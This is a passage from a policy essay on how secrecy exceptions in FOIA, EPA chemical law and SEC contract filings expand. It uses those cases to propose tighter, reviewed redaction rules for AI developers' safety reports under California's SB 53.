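Displacement explains how withholding survives a defeat, but not how it grows. After the Navy lost in the Supreme Court, Congress gave it a new exemption that kept its maps secret, which preserved existing secrecy without adding to it. Displacement also complicates the two cases in which exceptions grew little, because a count of altered papers would miss other restrictions. Defense agencies kept their power to impose secrecy orders on inventions while the NSA was asking for changes to papers, and the government restricted flu experiments after journals had published the results of earlier ones.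 Not all of this was displacement, since limits on experiments also reduce the risk of a laboratory accident.

### Real dangers, rising workloads and famous failures

Some exceptions may have grown because the world became more dangerous. *Freedom of Information Act in Post-9/11 World* (2003), a law review note, argued that judges should defer more to agencies after September 11, but only on homeland security and only if the agencies made a reasonable attempt to separate out what they could release.

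The extension of transport secrecy to railways meets the second condition, because terrorists were attacking trains. The EPA's decision to take whole plans offline does not meet the first, because Congress had already identified the dangerous sections. The broad reading of Exemption 2 does not meet the second, because agencies also used it for settlement guidelines and billing rules. A growing danger therefore explains part of the expansion after 2001, but not the part that covered information of little use to an attacker.

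Workload explains much of the growth in raw totals. FOIA requests more than doubled in a decade, and email multiplied the documents that employees could mark as classified. But workload cannot explain all of the increase in Exemption 2, whose use rose much faster than that of exemptions generally. Use of Exemption 3 also outpaced requests in GAO's figures, but mostly because of visa records. If we set aside workload and visa records, most of the remaining evidence that exceptions were used more often concerns Exemption 2. There is better evidence that exceptions widened in scope and were used for weaker reasons.

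People study exceptions that led to lawsuits, which are more likely to have grown, and this selection bias is hard to correct for. Agencies rarely use FOIA's Exemption 7(F), which protects people's physical safety, and it has attracted much less attention than Exemption 1. State laws and company policies may contain many more rarely used exceptions. Partisan criticism also adds to the impression that transparency is constantly declining. Pozen and Schudson point out that in 2004 House Democrats accused the Bush administration of gutting FOIA, and that in 2016 House Republicans declared the act broken under Obama.

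The bias can also make expansion look rarer than it is, because nobody can count the needless secrets that remain hidden. Critics know about the human radiation experiments because the government eventually released the documents. Eight well-documented exceptions therefore cannot show what share of all danger exceptions expand. They are more useful for comparing the conditions under which exceptions grew.

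### Why journals and cryptographers withheld so little

Scientists publish by default. Moynihan dates this habit to the seventeenth century and credits it with the success of Western science, since other people can test a published claim. A cryptographer following this habit in 1981 sent a paper to a journal, and the journal published it. At the Pentagon, the habit was to copy the classification from the last document to the next one.

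Authors and editors decided whether to publish, and both gained from publishing because authors wanted credit and editors wanted important papers. Anyone who preferred secrecy had to persuade them by identifying the paper and giving some explanation. Under this arrangement, the NSA raised concerns about two of roughly 46 papers.

The NSA's experience is the best evidence that these conditions mattered, because the agency handled patents and research papers under different systems at about the same time. It could have the Patent Office silence an inventor without explaining why, and it did so once for material that was already public and once in a case of doubt. With papers, it had to convince the author. The agency's expertise and its fear of foreign codebreakers were the same in both systems. The comparison is imperfect, because patents describe working devices and the best-known secrecy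 orders are the ones that inventors fought.

The conditions occurred together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. NIH had funded the flu research, so even the government's own experts faced a sponsor that preferred publication. A small exception also doesn't prove that people withheld the right amount, since editors who want good papers may overlook a real danger.

### Where AI developers and governments stand

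AI developers meet these conditions only in part. SB 53 makes publishing a safety framework the legal default, but developers can choose how much detail to write. Publishing can also help a developer. Anthropic's candor about its failures made at least one critic more confident in its reports, and a company may want customers, employees and regulators to have the same confidence.

Developers also have strong reasons to withhold information. A rival could learn from a developer's training methods, whereas a cryptographer lost little when competitors read a published proof. Pozen argues in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* that the digital economy has increased companies' incentive to guard their own data while collecting everyone else's. He also observes that American disclosure laws apply mostly to government rather than companies, so developers and their regulators have less experience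 with this kind of exception than federal agencies do.

The largest difference from the journals is that a developer can redact without first persuading anyone. It writes a justification and publishes the rest. If the incentives work as they did elsewhere, exceptions are most likely to grow where withholding is easiest, as developers claim trade secrets or leave details out of the document altogether. The labels on Anthropic's redactions are consistent with this, but there are too few to establish a pattern.

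Governments meet fewer of the conditions that keep exceptions narrow. FOIA makes release the default for federal records about AI, but an official who releases a test result gains little and takes the blame if someone misuses it. A requester who wants a second opinion on a refusal must sue, and the judge will probably defer to the agency. The government's published test reports lacked even that protection, because officials could stop issuing them without claiming an exemption.

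The testing framework also avoids the usual opposition to a hidden rule, because officials have shown it to the large AI companies that would normally be the first to object. Smaller competitors and the public have more reason to object, but they know much less about what the framework contains. The same problem could arise in California, where the public cannot request incident reports. The companies and the state will both know what happened, and neither has an obvious reason to press for the reports' release.

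## How to write a misuse exception for AI disclosure rules

SB 53 is too new to show how AI developers use their freedom to redact their own safety reports. Since 2019, public companies in the United States have had a similar freedom to redact the contracts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2016, by contrast, Congress required chemical companies to justify their trade secret claims to the EPA and to renew most of them after ten years. These two rules show how companies behave when they judge their own documents with and without a reviewer, but both protect commercial secrets, so they can't show how to judge whether a passage is dangerous.

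### Chemical secrets since 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies give EPA information about the chemicals they make and can claim parts of it, including a chemical's identity, as confidential. Since a 2016 reform, they have had to justify most of these claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* explains that the agency must rule within 90 days on every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and on a representative sample of at least a quarter of the other claims. When EPA denies a claim, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal in federal court.

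The reviewers were lenient at first. EDF, an environmental advocacy group, found that EPA had approved 97.8 percent of the first 667 claims on its public list in whole or in part, and had given the same boilerplate reason 608 times. By April 2025 EPA had decided 10,693 cases, and that share had fallen to 72 percent. EPA had approved every claim in 61 percent of the cases, denied every claim in 28 percent and approved some claims in the rest. Its totals do not separate denials for bad paperwork from denials because the information deserved no protection, so the 28 percent is not a rate of abuse. Still, companies failed to justify at least part of the secrecy they wanted in 39 percent of cases.

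Review is also slow. Based on EPA's totals, about 7,500 cases were still undecided in April 2025. Over the previous six months, EPA had finished about 1,400 cases and received about 1,900, so at least 5,500 of the undecided cases were more than six months old, although a later deadline may have applied to some.

The ten-year limit began to take effect on June 22, 2026, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. EPA now publishes a monthly list of claims that are about to expire. The list gives case numbers but no company names, according to another firm, Beveridge & Diamond, so each company has to check it against its own records. A company must certify and justify its claim again or risk having the information published. Mondaq reports that EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. It is too early to tell whether companies will let old claims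 lapse or renew them out of habit.

### Company contracts since 2019

Public companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them for investors. Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out a price or a formula had to send the SEC the full contract and a legal argument for withholding that information. One law firm told the SEC that its clients had paid from about $35,000 to more than $200,000 in legal fees for a single request.

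The SEC's staff rarely refused companies' requests, but its review changed the outcome of about 12 percent of them. According to the SEC's *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019), companies made about 6,500 requests in fiscal years 2014 to 2018, and the staff denied one. Companies narrowed 11 percent of their requests after the staff commented on them, and withdrew just under 1 percent because the staff thought the information probably mattered to investors.

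In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get approval before redacting text. Under the new rule, a company could cut whatever was both immaterial to investors and likely to cause competitive harm if published. It had to mark each cut with brackets and put a standard statement on the first page. SEC staff can still ask for the full text and tell the company to restore a passage, but they check only a selection of filings. The SEC predicted that companies would rarely redact anything its staff would have refused.

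Companies did start to redact more. Two corporate lawyers, Wilhelm and Byrne, estimate that companies filed 4,247 redacted exhibits in 2022, 61 percent more than the yearly average for 2012 to 2018, even though the total number of such exhibits, redacted or not, had trended downward. The estimate is rough because they searched for stock phrases that changed along with the rule. Some of the growth is probably innocent, because a company that wouldn't have spent $35,000 on an application to redact a harmless detail can now redact it almost for free.

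It is harder to tell whether companies also began to hide information that investors needed. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) compared redacted contracts with complete ones. It measured how quickly share prices adjusted to new information over the 253 trading days after a filing, and how much company insiders traded around the filing date (SMU Cox, *Redacted*, 2023). When filings were redacted, prices adjusted more slowly and insiders traded more, which suggests that some of the missing passages mattered. After the 2019 change, redactions became 23 percent more frequent and the insider trading became more pronounced, but prices did not adjust any more slowly.

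Later evidence is mixed. Alferov (2026), in *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality*, used a larger sample and a longer period, and found smaller increases in both redaction and insider trading than earlier work had. Han (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments*, found that after 2019, whether a company redacted was less closely linked to how much competition it faced and more closely linked to how obscurely it wrote its reports. This is consistent with some companies no longer using the exception for its original purpose, though a correlation can't prove it. Research summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022) found signs that managers had also used redactions to hide bad news when prior approval was required. Letting companies judge their own redactions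 seems to have led to more redaction, some of it for worse reasons, but not to a collapse in disclosure.

The most important finding for AI rules is that, before the change, many companies left fees out of the loan contracts they filed and put them in letters they didn't file. In *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, Saavedra (2023) read a large sample of loan contracts by hand and found that almost 73 percent left out fees. Fewer than 1 percent of the contracts mentioned a request to the SEC. Most of the others referred to a separate fee letter that the company never filed, so there were no brackets to show investors that something was missing. Saavedra obtained seven of these letters and estimated that the hidden fees cost an average of 1.11 percent of the loan a year, about two-fifths as much again as the interest margin. His sample covered only loans that limited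 the borrower's capital spending, and seven letters are very few. But the study shows that a procedure for redactions can do little when companies can move the information into another document.

### A harm test with three parts

SB 53 allows redactions "necessary" to protect public safety, and a developer can connect nearly any passage of a biology report to public safety. A tighter clause would require the developer to state whom each passage would help, what it would help them do, and how much it adds to what they could already find. "Could assist malicious actors" would not be enough. An acceptable answer might be that someone without training could use these prompts to get answers the model now refuses to give, and that nobody has published the prompts.

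Asking the third question would have exposed the flaw in some of the worst decisions in other fields. The NSA had George Davida silenced over material that was already published, and Greg Abbott withheld the locations of fertilizer stores even though he said people could find them by driving around.

The SEC's experience suggests, however, that the wording of a test may not be enough. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement of competitive harm. A company now has to show only that the information is immaterial and that it "customarily and actually" treats such information as private, according to Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*. If the harm requirement had been restraining companies, redactions should have risen again, but Alferov found no increase. Perhaps the requirement had stopped mattering once nobody routinely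 checked it. A harm test for AI reports would likewise do little unless a reader can compare the answers with the passage.

Answering the questions takes a specialist's time, and a full answer can be as dangerous as the passage. The developer should give the full answer to the reviewer and publish a shorter one.

### Marks, reasons and summaries

If a developer marks where it removed text, readers can see that something is missing, which they could not do with Saavedra's fee letters. But they learn little more if the reason given is generic. The SEC's first-page statement is nearly the same for every company, so investors cannot learn from it why a company cut a particular line. An AI rule should require a separate reason for each removed passage, as judges do with a Vaughn index. The developer should at least state the kind of harm, the kind of person the passage would help, and whether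 it is also claiming a trade secret. This would add little burden, although a precise reason can occasionally reveal the information it is meant to protect.

A summary of what was withheld helps the reader more than a reason for withholding it. If a developer removes the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards, it can still report how many it found, how often they worked and whether it has blocked them. METR got Anthropic to add a statement of this kind in 2025. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for models that developers use on their own research in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Reporting exactly how much computing power those models received might reveal a developer's strategy to a rival, so they suggest publishing a normalized figure and giving the details to a regulator. They also suggest telling auditors immediately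 how a model relates to earlier models, and telling the public after a short delay.

But the developer writes the summary and can make it flattering. "Testers found some limitations in our safeguards" could describe one failure or forty. Someone who has read the original should confirm that the summary is fair. Charnock and colleagues also admit that summaries can't remove a developer's worry about its reputation, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads in the full version. That worry doesn't justify withholding anything from the regulator.

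### An outside reader who can object

The chemical and SEC figures both suggest that review makes a difference even when reviewers are lenient, but not that every redaction needs approval in advance. A safety report comes out with a new model, so a slow reviewer would delay either the report or the model. EPA's backlog shows how easily that could happen. The developer could instead publish its redacted report on time and give the reviewer the full text the same day. The reviewer would then have a fixed period to respond.

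Few companies would fall under such a rule, so the reviewer could read every redaction, whereas the SEC's staff had more than 1,200 requests a year. The reviewer should be able to publish an objection without revealing the passage, for example by writing that the third redaction hides a test result and contains nothing an attacker could use. If the developer then restores the text, it should have to announce the change. The SEC does not require an explanation when a company refiles a contract with text restored, partly because it feared that an explanation would make the change look more important than it was. That may be sensible for investors, but in an AI rule it would remove the main deterrent, because a company that could restore the text quietly would lose nothing by trying to hide it.

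The reviewer could be a regulator or a private auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving private auditors deep access to developers' systems, records and staff. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one. Auditors would look at the whole organization, including models it uses only internally. Developers could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

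The problem is that developers would probably choose and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees public companies' accountants. They also want other ways to pay for audits, which seems the most important of their proposals. A state could charge developers a fee and assign the auditor itself.

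The reviewer needs a deadline as well as expertise. ISCAP, the expert appeals panel for classified records, is stricter than most judges, but its queue is decades long.

### Cryptographic commitments

A reviewer who asks for the full text a year later has to trust that the developer has not changed it. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law includes no way to prove that the stored copy is the original. A cryptographic commitment provides that proof with little effort.

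It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to find a second document that gives the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string today and the document later, and anyone can then run the calculation on the document to check that it gives the published string.

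Anthropic has been doing this with software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it published hashes for flaws that its models had found but maintainers had not yet fixed, and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix. It describes the procedure in *About this dashboard* (2026). Each hash covers a document on one finding, which includes a description, the location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and Anthropic's severity rating. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after sending the report, and when the disclosure period ends, it publishes the project's name and normally the full document. It never removes a hash from the list, and if it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn.

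By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes and reported 5,087 vulnerabilities, and it knew that maintainers had patched 629 of those reported. The case for secrecy is strong here because a full list would have given attackers thousands of vulnerabilities they could still exploit. The hashes let Anthropic keep the details secret while still allowing people to check its later descriptions.

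The hashes on Anthropic's list don't prove when Anthropic knew something, because the date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. To prove that, an outsider would need a copy of the list saved at the time. A hash also doesn't show that the sealed document is true or guarantee that anyone will open it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still sealed after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. In a later check, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated the list in bulk only twice, that the list's reveal dates were misleading and that some totals disagreed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected to the program's missing details and wrote that a company that "just says 'trust us'" is a big problem. Hashes answer only part of that complaint, because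 outsiders still cannot judge a finding until Anthropic reveals it.

A rule for safety reports could fix some of these weaknesses. The developer would hash each removed passage separately, so that it could later reveal one without revealing the rest. It would print the hashes in the published report, which would prevent it from hashing two versions of a passage and later revealing the more favorable one. The regulator would record the date. The developer should add a long random string to each passage before hashing it, because otherwise a reader could identify a short passage by hashing guesses and comparing the results. A whole-number percentage, for example, has only 101 possible values.

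### Expiry dates, counts and penalties

If a redaction has an expiry date, the person who wants the passage kept secret has to act, rather than the person who wants it released. The SEC used to approve redactions for a fixed period, but those that companies now judge for themselves last indefinitely, as Wilhelm and Byrne note.

Automatic expiry, as in the chemical law, would be a mistake for dangerous passages. A chemical company that forgets to renew loses its own trade secret, so it has good reason to renew on time, but an AI developer that forgets to renew the secrecy of instructions for making a toxin mainly endangers other people. When protection expires, the passage should instead go back to the reviewer, who would release it unless the developer could show that it still met the harm test. Protection for a trick for getting past a model's safeguards might expire 90 days after the developer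 blocks it, unless the trick also works on other models. Details about a pathogen could need protection for decades. The risk is that renewal becomes routine, as it did for secrecy orders on inventions.

Published counts let outsiders see whether an exception is growing. EPA posts its decisions in a spreadsheet with case numbers, short reasons and expiry dates, so anyone can count how often it says no, whereas Wilhelm and Byrne had to search thousands of filings for stock phrases. An AI regulator could publish the number of passages each developer removed, their length, the reasons given, and how many the reviewer disputed. A count alone would penalize developers who write more detailed reports, so the regulator should also publish the length of each document and the number of tests it describes.

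Penalties for withholding too much have a poor record. Wilhelm and Byrne knew of no serious penalty for over-redacting a contract by 2023 and did not expect one, and hardly any official has been punished for classifying too much, partly because it is hard to tell a bad-faith judgment about harm from an honest one. Regulators would do better to punish false statements, such as a summary that contradicts the redacted passage or a claim that information is secret when the developer has already published it. Regulators can prove these from the documents, especially if a hash lets them confirm that the original has not been altered. If they punished every mistaken redaction, a frightened developer might publish something dangerous or stop writing detailed reports.

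### Facts that no exception covers

A harm test can fail when a fact would help an attacker a little and the public a great deal, as a high score on a weapons test would. Arguing about such facts case by case gives the developer repeated chances to keep them secret, so the rule should settle in advance whether developers must disclose them.

The SEC has a list of this kind. Saavedra notes that a company cannot get confidential treatment for its interest expense, the identity of a customer that accounts for 10 percent of its business, or the dollar value of its backlog of orders. Loan fees are arguably a form of interest expense, and Saavedra suggests that this may be why few companies ask to redact them. But most of the contracts he read left the fees out anyway. A list that only forbids redaction encourages companies to put the fact somewhere else, so the list has to name facts that the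 report must state.

For an AI developer, the list should include:

- The overall result of every test for dangerous abilities, including tests that it started and abandoned.
- Anything that seriously limited a test, such as too little time or unqualified testers.
- The existence, date and severity of each safety incident.
- The thresholds and procedures it uses to decide on a release, and any change to them.

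The last item should also apply to government agencies that test models, although they could keep their test questions secret. A developer or agency could delay disclosing a listed fact for a short, fixed time while it fixed a weakness, but could not withhold the fact permanently.

Readers cannot tell when a report omits a required fact, but employees may know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events in addition to publication, an approach it describes as "trust but verify." Protecting employees is especially useful here because it costs little and works against omissions as well as redactions. A new rule should also protect contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover.

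### One biology report under two clauses

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, then launches the model. The developer would rather not publish six passages of its internal report. The loose clause lets it remove anything whose disclosure "could endanger public safety." The tight clause combines the harm test, the list and a reviewer.

| Passage | Excuse under the loose clause | Result under the tight clause |
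|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gave useful help on 14 of 40 laboratory tasks; the previous model managed 5 | Tells criminals which model to use | Publish |
| 2. Three prompts that get past the model's refusals | Lets readers repeat the attack | Withhold until blocked, with a summary |
| 3. The laboratory step on which the model helped most | Shows readers what to ask | Withhold, with a summary and a review after two years |
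| 4. The testers had two days and no virologist | Suggests that the model may be more dangerous than it seems | Publish |
| 5. A filter on biology questions failed for nine days | Reveals a weakness in the safeguards | Publish the failure and its dates; withhold the cause until repaired |
| 6. A week before launch, the company raised its limit for delaying a release from 12 tasks to 20 | Tells attackers how much risk the company accepts | Publish |

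Every excuse in the middle column is at least slightly plausible. Under the loose clause, the developer could remove all six passages and label each removal "public safety". It could then publish its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Under the tight clause, the same reader learns that the model would have failed the company's own limit eight days before launch, and that the testing was too hurried to show the worst the model could do. The reader does not learn the prompts, the laboratory step or the cause of the filter's failure. The developer might replace the prompts with a summary saying that testers found three ways past the refusals, that each worked in most attempts and that engineers have blocked two. The reviewer would confirm that the summary matches the original.

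Passage 1 shows why the harm test is not enough on its own. The score would help a criminal choose a model, and nobody else has published it, so a determined lawyer could argue that it meets all three parts of the test. The list prevents that argument. Passage 3 is the hardest case, because the step might be obvious to a biologist but not to a beginner. The reviewer needs to know enough biology to judge this, and should probably side with the developer when in doubt, since the summary already gives the public most of what it needs.

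The company could also have written a report that never mentioned the shortage of time or the new limit, and the loose clause would not have applied. Under the tight clause, leaving out either fact would break the law just as blacking it out would.

### Deference, thin reports, mosaics and leaks

Reviewers may defer to developers as judges defer to agencies. They may also want a job with a developer or fear losing access to it. Even government reviewers can be open to influence, since Saavedra cites research that linked companies' political connections to the SEC's approval of their requests. The EPA's early approvals were boilerplate, but its later denials show that a lenient reviewer can become stricter. Publishing counts of decisions helps because a reviewer who has approved everything for three years has to explain that record. A second reader, such as a university scientist with clearance,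 could also check a random sample of the decisions. These measures don't guarantee independence, but even a weak reviewer is likely to be better than none, judging by the 12 percent of contract requests that changed under the SEC's lenient staff.

Tight rules may also make developers write less. This is a serious problem, because the fee letters suggest that companies will do so if they can. The required facts set a minimum, but a developer could meet it with a bare list of numbers and drop the long, candid discussion that made Anthropic's reports useful. Lawmakers can reduce the temptation by keeping honest redaction easy. A developer that can remove a dangerous prompt with two sentences of explanation has less reason to leave the whole test out of its report. A developer with $500 million in revenue could easily afford the legal fees that SEC applicants paid before 2019, but weeks of argument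 over each passage would still be a burden.

The mosaic argument is sometimes right. In the invented report, the total of 14 tasks out of 40 is fairly harmless, but a score for each task would show which questions the model answers well. The developer could reasonably withhold the breakdown even though no single score is dangerous. A rule should permit such a claim if the developer tells the reviewer which other pieces an attacker would need, where they are and what they would reveal together. The reviewer could then test the claim, which judges in FOIA cases have rarely been able to do. When only the full collection is dangerous, vetted researchers could still get it through an arrangement like the one IBBIS runs for protein data.

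Finally, developers are right to worry that a government office holding all their unredacted reports would attract spies and criminals. A single theft could do more harm than many needless redactions. But the reviewer does not need to keep the text. The SEC already returns or destroys the contracts it has examined if the company follows the right procedure, and Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices. The regulator could keep only the hashes. If it needed a passage again, it could ask the developer for it and use them to check that nobody had altered it, though it would still depend on the developer not to lose or destroy the only copy.
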